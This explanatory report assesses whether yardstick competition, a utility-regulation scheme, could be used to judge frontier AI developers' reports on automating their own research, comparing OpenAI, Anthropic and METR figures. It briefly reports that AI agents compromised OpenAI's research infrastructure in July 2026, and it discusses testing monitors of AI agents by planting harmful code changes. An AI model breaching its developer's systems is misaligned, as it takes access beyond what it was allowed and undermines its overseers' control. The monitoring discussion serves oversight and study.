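# Yardstick competition for AI research automation reports: judging frontier developers against one another

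## What would it mean to judge AI developers' automation reports against one another?

Yardstick competition is a form of regulation in which a firm's pay, permissions or penalties depend on how it compares with similar firms. It comes from utility regulation. A water company knows much more about its own costs than its regulator does, so the regulator sets prices based on what comparable companies spend, a scheme the economist Andrei Shleifer formalised in 1985. Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, now publish automation reports, which state how much of their own research and development AI does, or how much AI speeds it up. Outsiders can check very little of what goes into these reports, and yardstick competition might help governments judge them.

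Researchers at these companies delegate a growing share of their work to AI agents, which write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this AI R&D automation. It could reinforce itself, since more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. When this loop needs no human at all, it is usually called recursive self-improvement.

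Governments care about the pace of AI progress because most of their possible responses are slow. AISI warns that abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards against them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that depend on the pace, such as whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in AI research and where to set regulatory thresholds. Whether automation will raise the pace much is uncertain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, allows that even full automation might only keep the present trend going. But if governments wait until they are certain, they may not have time to respond.

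### Faster progress and busier researchers

Automation reports contain many kinds of number, and readers easily confuse two of them.

The acceleration factor is how fast a developer's models are improving now, divided by how fast they improved in a stated earlier period. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases a safety threshold on this quantity, and a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example. If compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

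The choice of earlier period matters a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic's research from the inside during 2026. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. That earlier period was already fast, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities from outside, found that progress at the frontier had sped up by 90% in April 2024. Against the two years before *that*, today's pace would give a factor nearer 4. (This is rough, since it joins one developer's curve to the whole industry's.)

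Researcher uplift is how much more a researcher produces with AI than without it. It has to rise well above 2 before the pace of progress doubles. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the reason: AI assistance adds research work but not chips or data, and the easiest ideas go first. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher offering a personal estimate, puts numbers on the gap:

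- Anthropic's staff merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard production function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.
- Suppose the overall speed of research varies as uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45, an estimate Kwa takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 yields a speed-up of only 1.77.
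- On the same formula, doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are uncertain, and Kwa's uplift estimate drops to around 2 if AI writes wordier code than people do, but uplift and acceleration are still distinct. A company can truthfully report in the same month that AI has more than doubled its researchers' output and that its overall progress has not doubled. A developer can also raise its acceleration factor without help from AI, by starting to buy chips faster than before. This is presumably why Anthropic counts a doubling towards its threshold only where automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

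### Why outsiders depend on the developers

The companies hold nearly all the data needed to calculate either number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from within the companies can. US law requires them to disclose little of it. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research.

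In August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its newest models had started a steeper trend, while IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. An official who read both had no good way to tell which was right. METR's investigation supported acceleration three months later, but it required deep access to one company, and the public version has redactions.

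An earlier METR review shows what can go wrong without such access. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. A reader with only the published argument could not have known that the conclusion held up even though the argument didn't.

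None of this requires bad faith. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability, which leaves the company less sure of its assessments. But a regulator can't tell whether a developer is really struggling to measure capability or just finds it convenient to say so. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares the situation to a law that makes Walmart publish its income in a world without auditors, where Walmart could comply in full and nobody would know whether the number was right.

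### Reasons to aim high and reasons to aim low

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of their AI research is automated, so a regulator cannot correct their reports by marking them all down, as it could if they always exaggerated.

A high automation figure attracts customers, investors and recruits. Chan and colleagues expect organisations with strong results to publish them for marketing and recruiting, and those with weak results to omit them or report them selectively. OpenAI's research publication *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. OpenAI also used the number that month in a business essay about how much more work customers will find worth paying for. There is no evidence that the number is wrong, but it has a commercial use besides informing the public.

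Reporting a low figure helps a developer stay below safety thresholds and avoid political attention. Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate automation "for fear of government intervention". Companies set some of the thresholds themselves. Anthropic ties a doubling of progress to demanding measures, including comprehensive logs of critical development work and outside review of its risk reports, and it also determines whether the doubling has occurred. Under-reporting, in which a developer reports a lower acceleration factor than it believes to be true, is the kind of misreporting that should worry a safety regulator most.

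Both incentives can affect the same number. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in the filing US companies make before a public offering, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) Investors may well take "imminently" as good news, while for a regulator the difference between "imminently" and "already" determines whether safeguards are due. Anthropic need not have chosen its wording for this reason. METR's interval runs from 1.3 to 3 and the threshold is 2, so a developer could report being above or below the threshold without writing anything it knew to be false.

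### Comparing a report with its peers

Suppose a bakery employs four delivery drivers on similar rounds and pays them by the hour. The owner can't ride along and has no record of the traffic. If one driver reports that the round took six hours because of traffic, but the other three report four hours each, the first driver's explanation is harder to believe. If all four report six hours, snow probably slowed them all, though the drivers may instead have settled on the same inflated figure.

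The owner is using the other drivers as a yardstick, which works to the extent that the same things slow everyone down. Snow is a common shock because it affects all the drivers, unlike a flat tyre. For AI developers, a common shock is an event that moves all their true figures together. Anthropic gives a possible future example, a sudden drop in the supply of compute or electricity. Another common shock has probably happened already. The speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a shift towards reinforcement learning at several developers.

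A firm-specific shock changes one developer's figure but not the others'. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. If that slowed its progress, an honest OpenAI report for the summer would have looked low compared with its rivals' reports.

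A developer's reported acceleration factor is the sum *r* = *c* + *f* + *s*, where *c* is the part common to all developers, *f* is the part due to its own circumstances, and *s* is whatever it adds or subtracts by shading. Subtracting the average of the other developers' reports removes *c* and leaves *f* and *s*, each measured against the others' average. If three developers report 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and a fourth reports 1.3, the fourth is 0.7 below the average of its peers. The regulator learns that the fourth developer was either unlucky in its circumstances or under-reporting, but not which. If all four report 1.3 when the truth is 2, the shared shading cancels along with *c*, so the differences are zero and the regulator learns nothing from them.

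### Three uses of a comparison

The most modest use of comparison is to pick out reports that need checking. The regulator compares firms on a common measure, which is called relative benchmarking, and sends inspectors or asks questions when one firm's figure stands apart. The gap itself need not carry any consequence, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary inspection or inquiry. OpenAI would have been a good candidate for inspection after its July pause, and the explanation would have been quick to find. This use requires someone with enough access to follow up, because the comparison can't separate *f* from *s*.

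A regulator can go further and attach rewards or penalties to relative standing, which makes the scheme yardstick competition in the full sense. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Yardstick Regulation* explains that basing a utility's prices on the costs of comparable firms gives it a strong incentive to cut its own costs. Copying this design directly would work badly for AI developers, because their regulator wants the reported acceleration factor to be true, whereas a water regulator wants costs to fall. If the regulator rewards developers for reporting less acceleration than their peers, they will mostly just report lower figures. Any reward or penalty would have to depend on something closer to accuracy.

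Regulators could also use the group's figures to set a threshold. They might require extra safeguards from any developer whose acceleration factor exceeds its peers' median by half. But comparing developers with their peers cancels *c*, the part common to all of them, which is a defect here. A water regulator wants to filter out a drought that raises every company's costs, since no company is to blame. Governments, however, fear a speed-up shared by all AI developers, and a threshold that rises with the group would not detect it. Alternatively, the group's figure could trigger duties for everyone, say once the median factor reaches 2. This would take the shared speed-up into account, and it would give every developer the same reason to keep the median low.

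### Existing proposals

No regulator is known to judge automation reports against one another in any of these ways, and there appears to be no published proposal to do so. Applying yardstick competition to these reports extends existing theory to a use that has no track record.

Several proposals would supply parts of a yardstick scheme. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers share measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and that certified assessors evaluate those measurements by common methods. Any yardstick requires common methods, but OpenAI doesn't propose that one company's figure should affect how the government treats another's. IFP wants developers to publish much of the relevant data but advises against legally requiring it, so developers who expect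 to look bad could stay out of the comparison. Anthropic already makes some commitments conditional on the safeguards its competitors adopt, but not on their rates of progress.

Chan and colleagues come closest to proposing a group figure. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates, and note that aggregation makes a company's data less sensitive. They also warn that companies may define tasks and attribute work to AI differently, so comparing or even adding up their metrics could mislead. An aggregate alone would not be enough for yardstick competition, because the regulator would have to hold each developer's figure separately, even if it published only the total.

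## How does Shleifer's scheme work, and which of its assumptions hold for AI developers?

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) showed that a regulator can get every local monopoly to choose the efficient level of cost without knowing that level, provided it can see what similar firms spend. US Medicare was already paying hospitals in much this way. Shleifer's proof relies on several features of utilities that AI development lacks.

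### The model

Each firm is the only seller in its town. It sells *q*(*p*) units at price *p*, and each unit costs *c* to produce. (This *c* is not the common part of a report.) The firm can lower *c* by buying better pumps or managing more tightly, and it must spend *R*(*c*) to bring its unit cost down to *c*. Each further reduction costs more than the last.

Society's gain from the service is *S*(*p*), the value customers get beyond what they pay, plus the firm's profit:

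*W* = *S*(*p*) + (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*) − *R*(*c*)

Two conditions make this as large as possible. The price should equal the unit cost, because at any higher price some customers go without water that they value at more than it costs to supply. The firm should also economise by the right amount. Taking one more pound off the unit cost saves *q* pounds, one for each unit sold, and requires −*R*′(*c*) pounds of extra spending. (*R*′ is the slope of *R*. It is negative because a lower cost takes more spending, hence the minus sign.) The firm should continue until the saving and the spending are equal:

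−*R*′(*c*) = *q*

A regulator that knew *R* could work out this cost and set the price to match. But only the firm knows *R*, and it gains by claiming that savings are hard to find.

Under traditional cost-plus pricing, the price equals the firm's own unit cost. Bisceglia, Cellini and Grilli (2019) point out in *On the optimality of the yardstick regulation* that the firm then invests nothing in lowering that cost. It would have to pay for the investment, and its price would fall by everything it saved. Even if the regulator refunded the investment, the firm would be indifferent to making it.

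Shleifer's regulator cuts the link between a firm's own cost and its own price. Firm *i* charges *p*ᵢ, the average unit cost of the other firms, and receives a payment *T*ᵢ, the average of what the others spent on lowering their costs. (Without the payment, a price equal to unit cost would leave nothing to cover that spending.) This is a leave-one-out yardstick, because each firm's standard comes only from the other firms' figures. The firm's profit is

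*π*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) × *q*(*p*ᵢ) + *T*ᵢ − *R*(*c*ᵢ)

A firm can't change *p*ᵢ or *T*ᵢ by changing its own costs. If it cuts its unit cost by a pound, it keeps the whole saving of *q*(*p*ᵢ) pounds, so it goes on cutting until −*R*′(*c*ᵢ) = *q*(*p*ᵢ). Identical firms under the same rule end up with the same cost, so each firm's price equals its own cost and both conditions for the social optimum hold. The payment *T*ᵢ covers what each firm spent on cutting costs, and profits are zero.

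In the version of the model in Armstrong and Sappington's *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (2005), the regulator can do this without knowing the demand curve or *R*. It observes only the unit cost each firm reached and the amount each firm spent.

### An example with four water companies

Suppose four companies each sell 10 units whatever the price, and each starts with a unit cost of £20. To lower its unit cost to *c*, a company must spend *R*(*c*) = (20 − *c*)²/2. The first £1 reduction requires 50p of spending, the tenth £9.50 and the eleventh £10.50. Each reduction saves £10 across the ten units, so reductions are worthwhile only up to the tenth, and the efficient unit cost is £10. (In calculus, −*R*′(*c*) = 20 − *c*, which equals the 10 units sold when *c* is 10.) Reaching it requires £50 of spending and lowers each company's total cost, including that spending, from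 £200 to £150.

Under cost-plus pricing, all four companies keep their unit costs at £20. Under the leave-one-out yardstick, one company might cut its unit cost to £10 before the others do. The others' costs are still £20, so it still charges £20. It takes in £200, spends £150 and makes a profit of £50. The others follow for the same reason, prices fall to £10, and the profits disappear. A company that kept its unit cost at £20 would now collect £100 from customers and £50 from the regulator against costs of £200, and would lose £50.

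The incentive is weaker under a uniform yardstick, where the price is the average of all four unit costs, including the company's own. Assume that the payment *T*ᵢ works as before. A pound off a company's unit cost now takes 25p off its own price, so it keeps only £7.50 of each £10 it saves. It stops where 20 − *c* = 7.5, at a unit cost of £12.50. (If *T*ᵢ were also an average over all four, the company would bear only three-quarters of its spending too, and would choose £10 again.)

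This matters more in smaller groups. With *n* companies the unit cost is 10 + 10/*n*, which is £11 for ten companies but £15 for two. In *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003) calculate a bigger gap for a two-firm market in which customers buy less as the price rises. The efficient unit cost there is 4, and the uniform yardstick leads to 13.1. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a regulator that included each developer's own figure in its standard would weaken the incentive considerably.

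*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) also considers a best-practice yardstick, which sets the standard at the best figure in the group. In the water example, a company that cuts its costs below the others' lowers its own price by as much as it saves, so no company wants to go first, even though the standard sounds stricter than an average. Any shared unit cost between £10 and £20 can therefore persist.

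### What the scheme demands of the regulator

Real firms differ. A company in a hilly town pays more for pumping however well it is run, and a price based on flat towns could bankrupt it. Shleifer's mechanism can adjust for observable differences like this, usually with a regression, a statistical estimate of how much each characteristic adds to cost. If hills add an estimated £3 to a unit cost of £10, based on other companies' figures, a company in a hilly town may charge £13.

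The correction works for characteristics the regulator can see and the company can't change. If a company could choose its terrain or its classification, it would choose whatever raised its price. Armstrong and Sappington add that the regulator needs detailed knowledge of how the companies differ. If it corrects badly, some companies suffer hardship, others collect unearned profits, and companies spend too much or too little on cutting costs.

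The regulator must also be willing to let a company that falls behind lose money. Le Lannier (2009), in *Contractual Design and Renegotiation*, quotes Shleifer's view that the regulator must "commit himself not to pay attention to the firms' complaints". In the example, a company that stays at £20 loses £50. If it expects the regulator to cover that loss, it loses nothing by staying at £20, and the companies are back under cost-plus pricing.

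Such a commitment is hard to keep, partly because some complaints are justified. Le Lannier's model includes a shock that nobody foresaw when the regulator set the rule, such as an accident on one company's gas network. A rigid rule then penalizes that company for bad luck. If the companies suspect that the regulator will give way under pressure, the rule also influences them much less, even before anything goes wrong. A regulator in a weak position may do better to write renegotiation into the contract from the start.

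Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, questions how much comparison adds in the first place. If the regulator can move money between firms and the public at no cost, and doesn't mind who ends up with it, yardstick competition doesn't help. The water example shows why. Suppose the regulator fixes every company's price at £20 for good and never compares them. Each company keeps whatever it saves, so each cuts its unit cost to £10, exactly as it would under the yardstick, and makes a profit of £50. Comparison would only have moved the £50 from the company to its customers. (This is so neat because sales are fixed. Otherwise a price of £20 would also drive some customers away.)

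Sobel also found that yardstick competition can discourage investment. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, explain that the problem arises when the regulator doesn't commit to its rule before firms invest. The regulator can then wait until each company has spent its £50, learn from the comparison that their unit costs are now £10, and pay them only £10 a unit. Companies that expect this will not spend the £50. Sobel concludes that it may be best to limit what the regulator can find out.

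### Testing the assumptions on AI developers

Shleifer's assumption that the regulator is ignorant holds very well for AI, because no government knows what acceleration factor a given developer ought to have or how precisely the developer could measure it. The other assumptions hold less well.

**Observed costs.** Shleifer's regulator sees what each company spent, whereas an AI regulator would see only what each developer reports. Relying on reports would not necessarily weaken the scheme. If the water regulator had to do the same, a company would gain nothing by lying, because its report doesn't affect its own price under the leave-one-out yardstick. It would still gain by cutting its true cost, because it pays that cost whatever it reports.

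Any penalty for an AI developer, by contrast, would depend on its reported acceleration factor rather than its true one, so the developer could avoid the penalty by changing the report without changing its research. Armstrong and Sappington treat schemes based on reports as a separate problem. In those schemes, a firm's payment depends on its own report and its peer's, and honest reporting is only one possible outcome.

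**Separate markets.** The water companies serve different towns, so none of them is affected by what the others may charge. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Suppose that four developers all have a true factor of 2, and that the regulator imposes extra duties on any developer well above the average of the others. If one developer reports 1.4, the average that each of the other three is compared with drops from 2 to 1.8, leaving each of them 0.2 above it despite reporting honestly. The leave-one-out yardstick prevents a developer from shifting its own standard, but the developer can still shift its rivals' standards, and competition gives it a commercial reason to do so.

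Regulators can still use yardsticks when firms are rivals. *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition* (Yang and Zentefis, 2023) derives the best policy for competing firms whose costs are private, which includes a cap on each firm's price that depends on its competitors' prices. However, the regulator in that model also uses taxes and subsidies, and the firms report prices at which they then have to sell. A developer that reports a factor of 1.4 doesn't have to do anything differently as a result.

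Shleifer's scheme assumes agreement on which direction is better. A lower unit cost is good for water customers, as long as the company doesn't overspend to reach it. People disagree about whether lower acceleration is good for AI research. Slower progress gives governments more time to test safeguards, but it also delays any benefits from the next models, perhaps in medicine.

I think this is the deepest mismatch, because it concerns more than whether to reward high figures or low ones. Shleifer's regulator doesn't need to know the efficient cost, because each company weighs a £10 saving against the spending needed to achieve it and finds the right point by itself. A developer bears only a small part of the harm if criminals misuse a model released before its safeguards were ready, and it collects only a small part of the benefit if a drug arrives sooner. Its choice of pace is therefore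 weak evidence of which pace is best for everyone, and comparing four such choices doesn't help.

**No spillovers.** In the basic model, one company's cost-cutting doesn't affect any other company's costs. Armstrong and Sappington show that the scheme weakens when firms benefit from each other's improvements. Suppose that when one water company cuts its unit cost by £1, the unit costs of the other three each fall by 10p. Its own price then falls by 10p, so it gains only 90p per unit from a cut worth £1.30 per unit to society.

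AI developers learn a lot from one another. A developer that published a better way to monitor AI agents would help its rivals catch up, which would lower its own standing under yardstick competition. Safety regulators usually want developers to share such methods, so this penalty for sharing is a serious drawback.

**Comparable firms.** Developers differ in size, in how fast they are adding compute, and in how much research they had already automated in the earlier period. Four developers are far too few to correct for all these differences. Each developer's leave-one-out standard rests on the other three reports, and a regression with a constant and two characteristics will normally fit any three reports perfectly, whether or not those characteristics matter. Developers also choose some of these characteristics. If the regulator corrected for growth in compute, a developer could excuse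 a high factor by pointing to the chips it had decided to buy.

**Commitment.** Shleifer's regulator must commit to ignoring firms' explanations for their results, but a safety regulator should listen to explanations such as OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026. A regulator that uses comparison only to decide whom to inspect avoids this problem, because developers can explain themselves during the inspection.

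Sobel's point about investment applies to measurement. Measuring acceleration carefully takes staff time and may require giving outsiders access, and a developer that finds a high factor may face stricter duties as a result. If a government announces the consequences only after reading the reports, developers have a reason to measure less.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche find that when firms report year after year on costs they can't change, a regulator that can't commit to its future policy can do as well as one that can. But it must be able to impose a heavy loss in the first round on a firm that reports a high cost while its peer reports a low one. The longer the firm could profit from a lie, the heavier that loss has to be. The result also assumes that firms can't change their costs, whereas developers can change their acceleration.

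Shleifer's scheme assumes that firms choose their costs once. Bisceglia and colleagues let firms invest continuously, and find that the yardstick still leads identical firms to the efficient outcome if they make their plans at the start and keep to them. If the firms keep adjusting to everyone's current costs, the outcome is no longer efficient, though it is probably still better than with no regulation. AI developers watch each other's releases closely, so they are much more like the firms that keep adjusting.

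### What could stand in for cost and effort

An AI regulator would have to compare developers on something other than cost, and its choice would determine what they tried to improve. It would also need a different reward, perhaps fewer inspections or lighter duties, because no government sets the price of AI models. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* recommends general measures that firms can affect. Cost per kilowatt hour, for example, is more general than line maintenance cost per kilowatt hour, so a company judged on it has more ways to improve.

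The most literal adaptation of Shleifer's scheme replaces unit cost with the pace of research, measured by the acceleration factor, and replaces effort with holding back research. Even if the regulator could observe the acceleration factor directly, developers would slow down only until the reward no longer made up for the business they lost. The size of the reward would therefore determine the pace, and comparing developers would not help the regulator choose that size.

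Comparing safeguards relative to pace avoids a judgement about how fast is too fast, since a developer may speed up as long as its safeguards keep up. But dividing the safeguards score by the reported pace works badly, because a developer can raise the ratio just by reporting a lower pace. Suppose inspectors score a developer's safeguards at 6 out of 10 and it reports a factor of 2, for a ratio of 3. It can raise the ratio to 4 by improving its safeguards to 8 or by reporting a factor of 1.5.

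A better measure would leave out the reported factor. Inspectors could plant harmful changes in a developer's code and record what share its monitoring catches. This measure is general in the sense above, because the developer may use human reviewers, AI monitors or anything else that works. It also accounts for pace without anyone having to report it, because catching the same share takes more effort as AI agents write more code. Money spent on safety would be a worse measure, since it would reward spending even when the spending achieves nothing.

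Accuracy of reporting fits Shleifer's model best. The error in a developer's reported factor takes the place of cost, and careful measurement takes the place of effort. Error is plainly bad and reducing it costs money. The regulator doesn't know how small the error could reasonably be, but the other developers' errors would give it an idea. If inspectors established the true factors and found that three developers were within 0.2 while the fourth was 0.7 out, the fourth couldn't easily claim that nobody could have measured more closely. The regulator could allow each developer the average error of the others and penalise anything beyond that. A developer would then gain from measuring better, and its penalty wouldn't depend on whether its true factor was high or low. All the developers might still settle for equally careless measurement, a form of the collusion that Shleifer recognised as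 an important limitation.

The regulator can't measure a developer's error by how far its report is from its peers' reports, because a developer whose progress really was unusual would look inaccurate and would do better to report something near the average. So the regulator needs inspections that establish the truth in at least some cases, and inspections are not yet precise enough. With an interval as wide as METR's for Anthropic, inspectors could not tell an error of 0.2 from one of 0.7.

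## What do frontier developers report, and can the figures be compared?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed figures on research automation, but the figures mostly measure different things. OpenAI reports how much its researchers use AI agents. Anthropic reports how much code its engineers produce, how much faster its staff think they work and, more vaguely, how fast the whole company is progressing. A regulator comparing the two companies today would find very few pairs of comparable figures, and would have to calculate the best pair itself from public benchmarks.

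### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures running time. OpenAI added up how long its research organisation's agents ran in mid-August 2026, converted the total into eight-hour days, and compared it with the human labour in the same organisation. That comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The total includes subagents, which other agents start, so a single request can add the running time of many agents. An hour spent on a dead end counts the same as an hour spent fixing a bug.

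OpenAI also reports spending on inference, which is the running of a trained model. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. These figures are not directly comparable between developers, because OpenAI values inference at the API prices it charges outside customers, and each developer has its own price list. If OpenAI halved its prices, the median would fall to about $300 without any change in how its researchers work. OpenAI also uses "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

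Task success is a closer measure of research output. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents did what researchers asked, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty from January to July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The results also exclude sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Another developer could publish its own success rate, but if it used a different classifier and different tasks, a gap between the two rates would mean little.

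None of these numbers is an acceleration factor. OpenAI warns that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with them, because the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and because experiments need compute. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

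### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold rise in merged code, meaning code engineers have added to the company's shared codebase. Anthropic compares the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with that in 2024. It says output was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within that period gives much the same result. Tom's Hardware, however, gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Kwa notes that output per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025. If output rose steadily through that year, including 2025 in the baseline would reduce the eightfold rise to about sevenfold.

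The average also depends on who counts as an active contributor. Anthropic includes anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months, so a salesperson who tries coding once pulls the average down. Kwa mentions that barely useful code, such as a tool nobody would have bothered to write by hand, pushes it up. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

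Anthropic has also published test results. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI reports a similar measure of task success, but it groups tasks by how long they would take a person, while Anthropic groups them by how vague they are. Anthropic also asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, raised it about 52-fold in April 2026. That result doesn't show that Anthropic's research, or even its training, became 52 times faster.

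Staff estimates of AI's effect on their output have climbed quickly. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the gain from the most capable internal model at about 12-fold on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

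The company's statements about its overall pace are vaguer. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

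In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, but it was equally compatible with a factor of 1.2, so it would be of little use in a comparison. Another developer could publish the same sentence with a very different private estimate.

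Similarly worded figures can also use different baselines. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI. An acceleration factor instead compares the current pace with that of an earlier period. A company that doubled its pace purely by hiring would therefore have an acceleration factor of 2 but show no speed-up on Anthropic's measure.

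Anthropic has also commented on its pace in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Kwa points out that the method behind the April statement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later rise comes from faster research rather than a change of method.

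### Google and other developers

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that AI generates about half of new code at Google, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's figure is more than 80% of merged code. Both are shares of code, so this is one of the few pairs of figures with roughly the same unit. But Google's figure covers the whole company, most of which does not develop frontier models. A share of code is also a poor guide to speed, because engineers might save much less than half their coding time if AI wrote only the easiest half of the code.

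The comparisons below leave out Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, though those companies may still publish relevant material. METR has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but its website features an assessment of research acceleration only for Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

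METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates on which those models became available to most employees. Outsiders who see only public launches may not know that the company is already using a stronger model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

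The main estimate comes from METR, which measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and plotting the scores against time shows how fast a developer's models are improving. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

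The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean Anthropic has barely sped up, while 2.9 would put it far past its own threshold. If a regulator let each developer choose its own assumptions, the estimates would therefore reflect those choices as much as the developers' progress.

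When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the climb since then look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then overstate what their models can do, and 1.9 might be the better estimate for Anthropic. In any yardstick scheme, a regulator needs to put all developers on one scale, and this result suggests that doing so can move a developer's factor by half a point even if no one misreports anything.

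Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed with its headline finding of a doubling. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results, and it is uncertain how far it applies to less tidy work. It also rests on non-benchmark evidence, most of which readers cannot see.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the acceleration is a factor of 2, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8, on the simplest arithmetic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

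Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the kind of figure a regulator would want to compare across developers. Even publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain.

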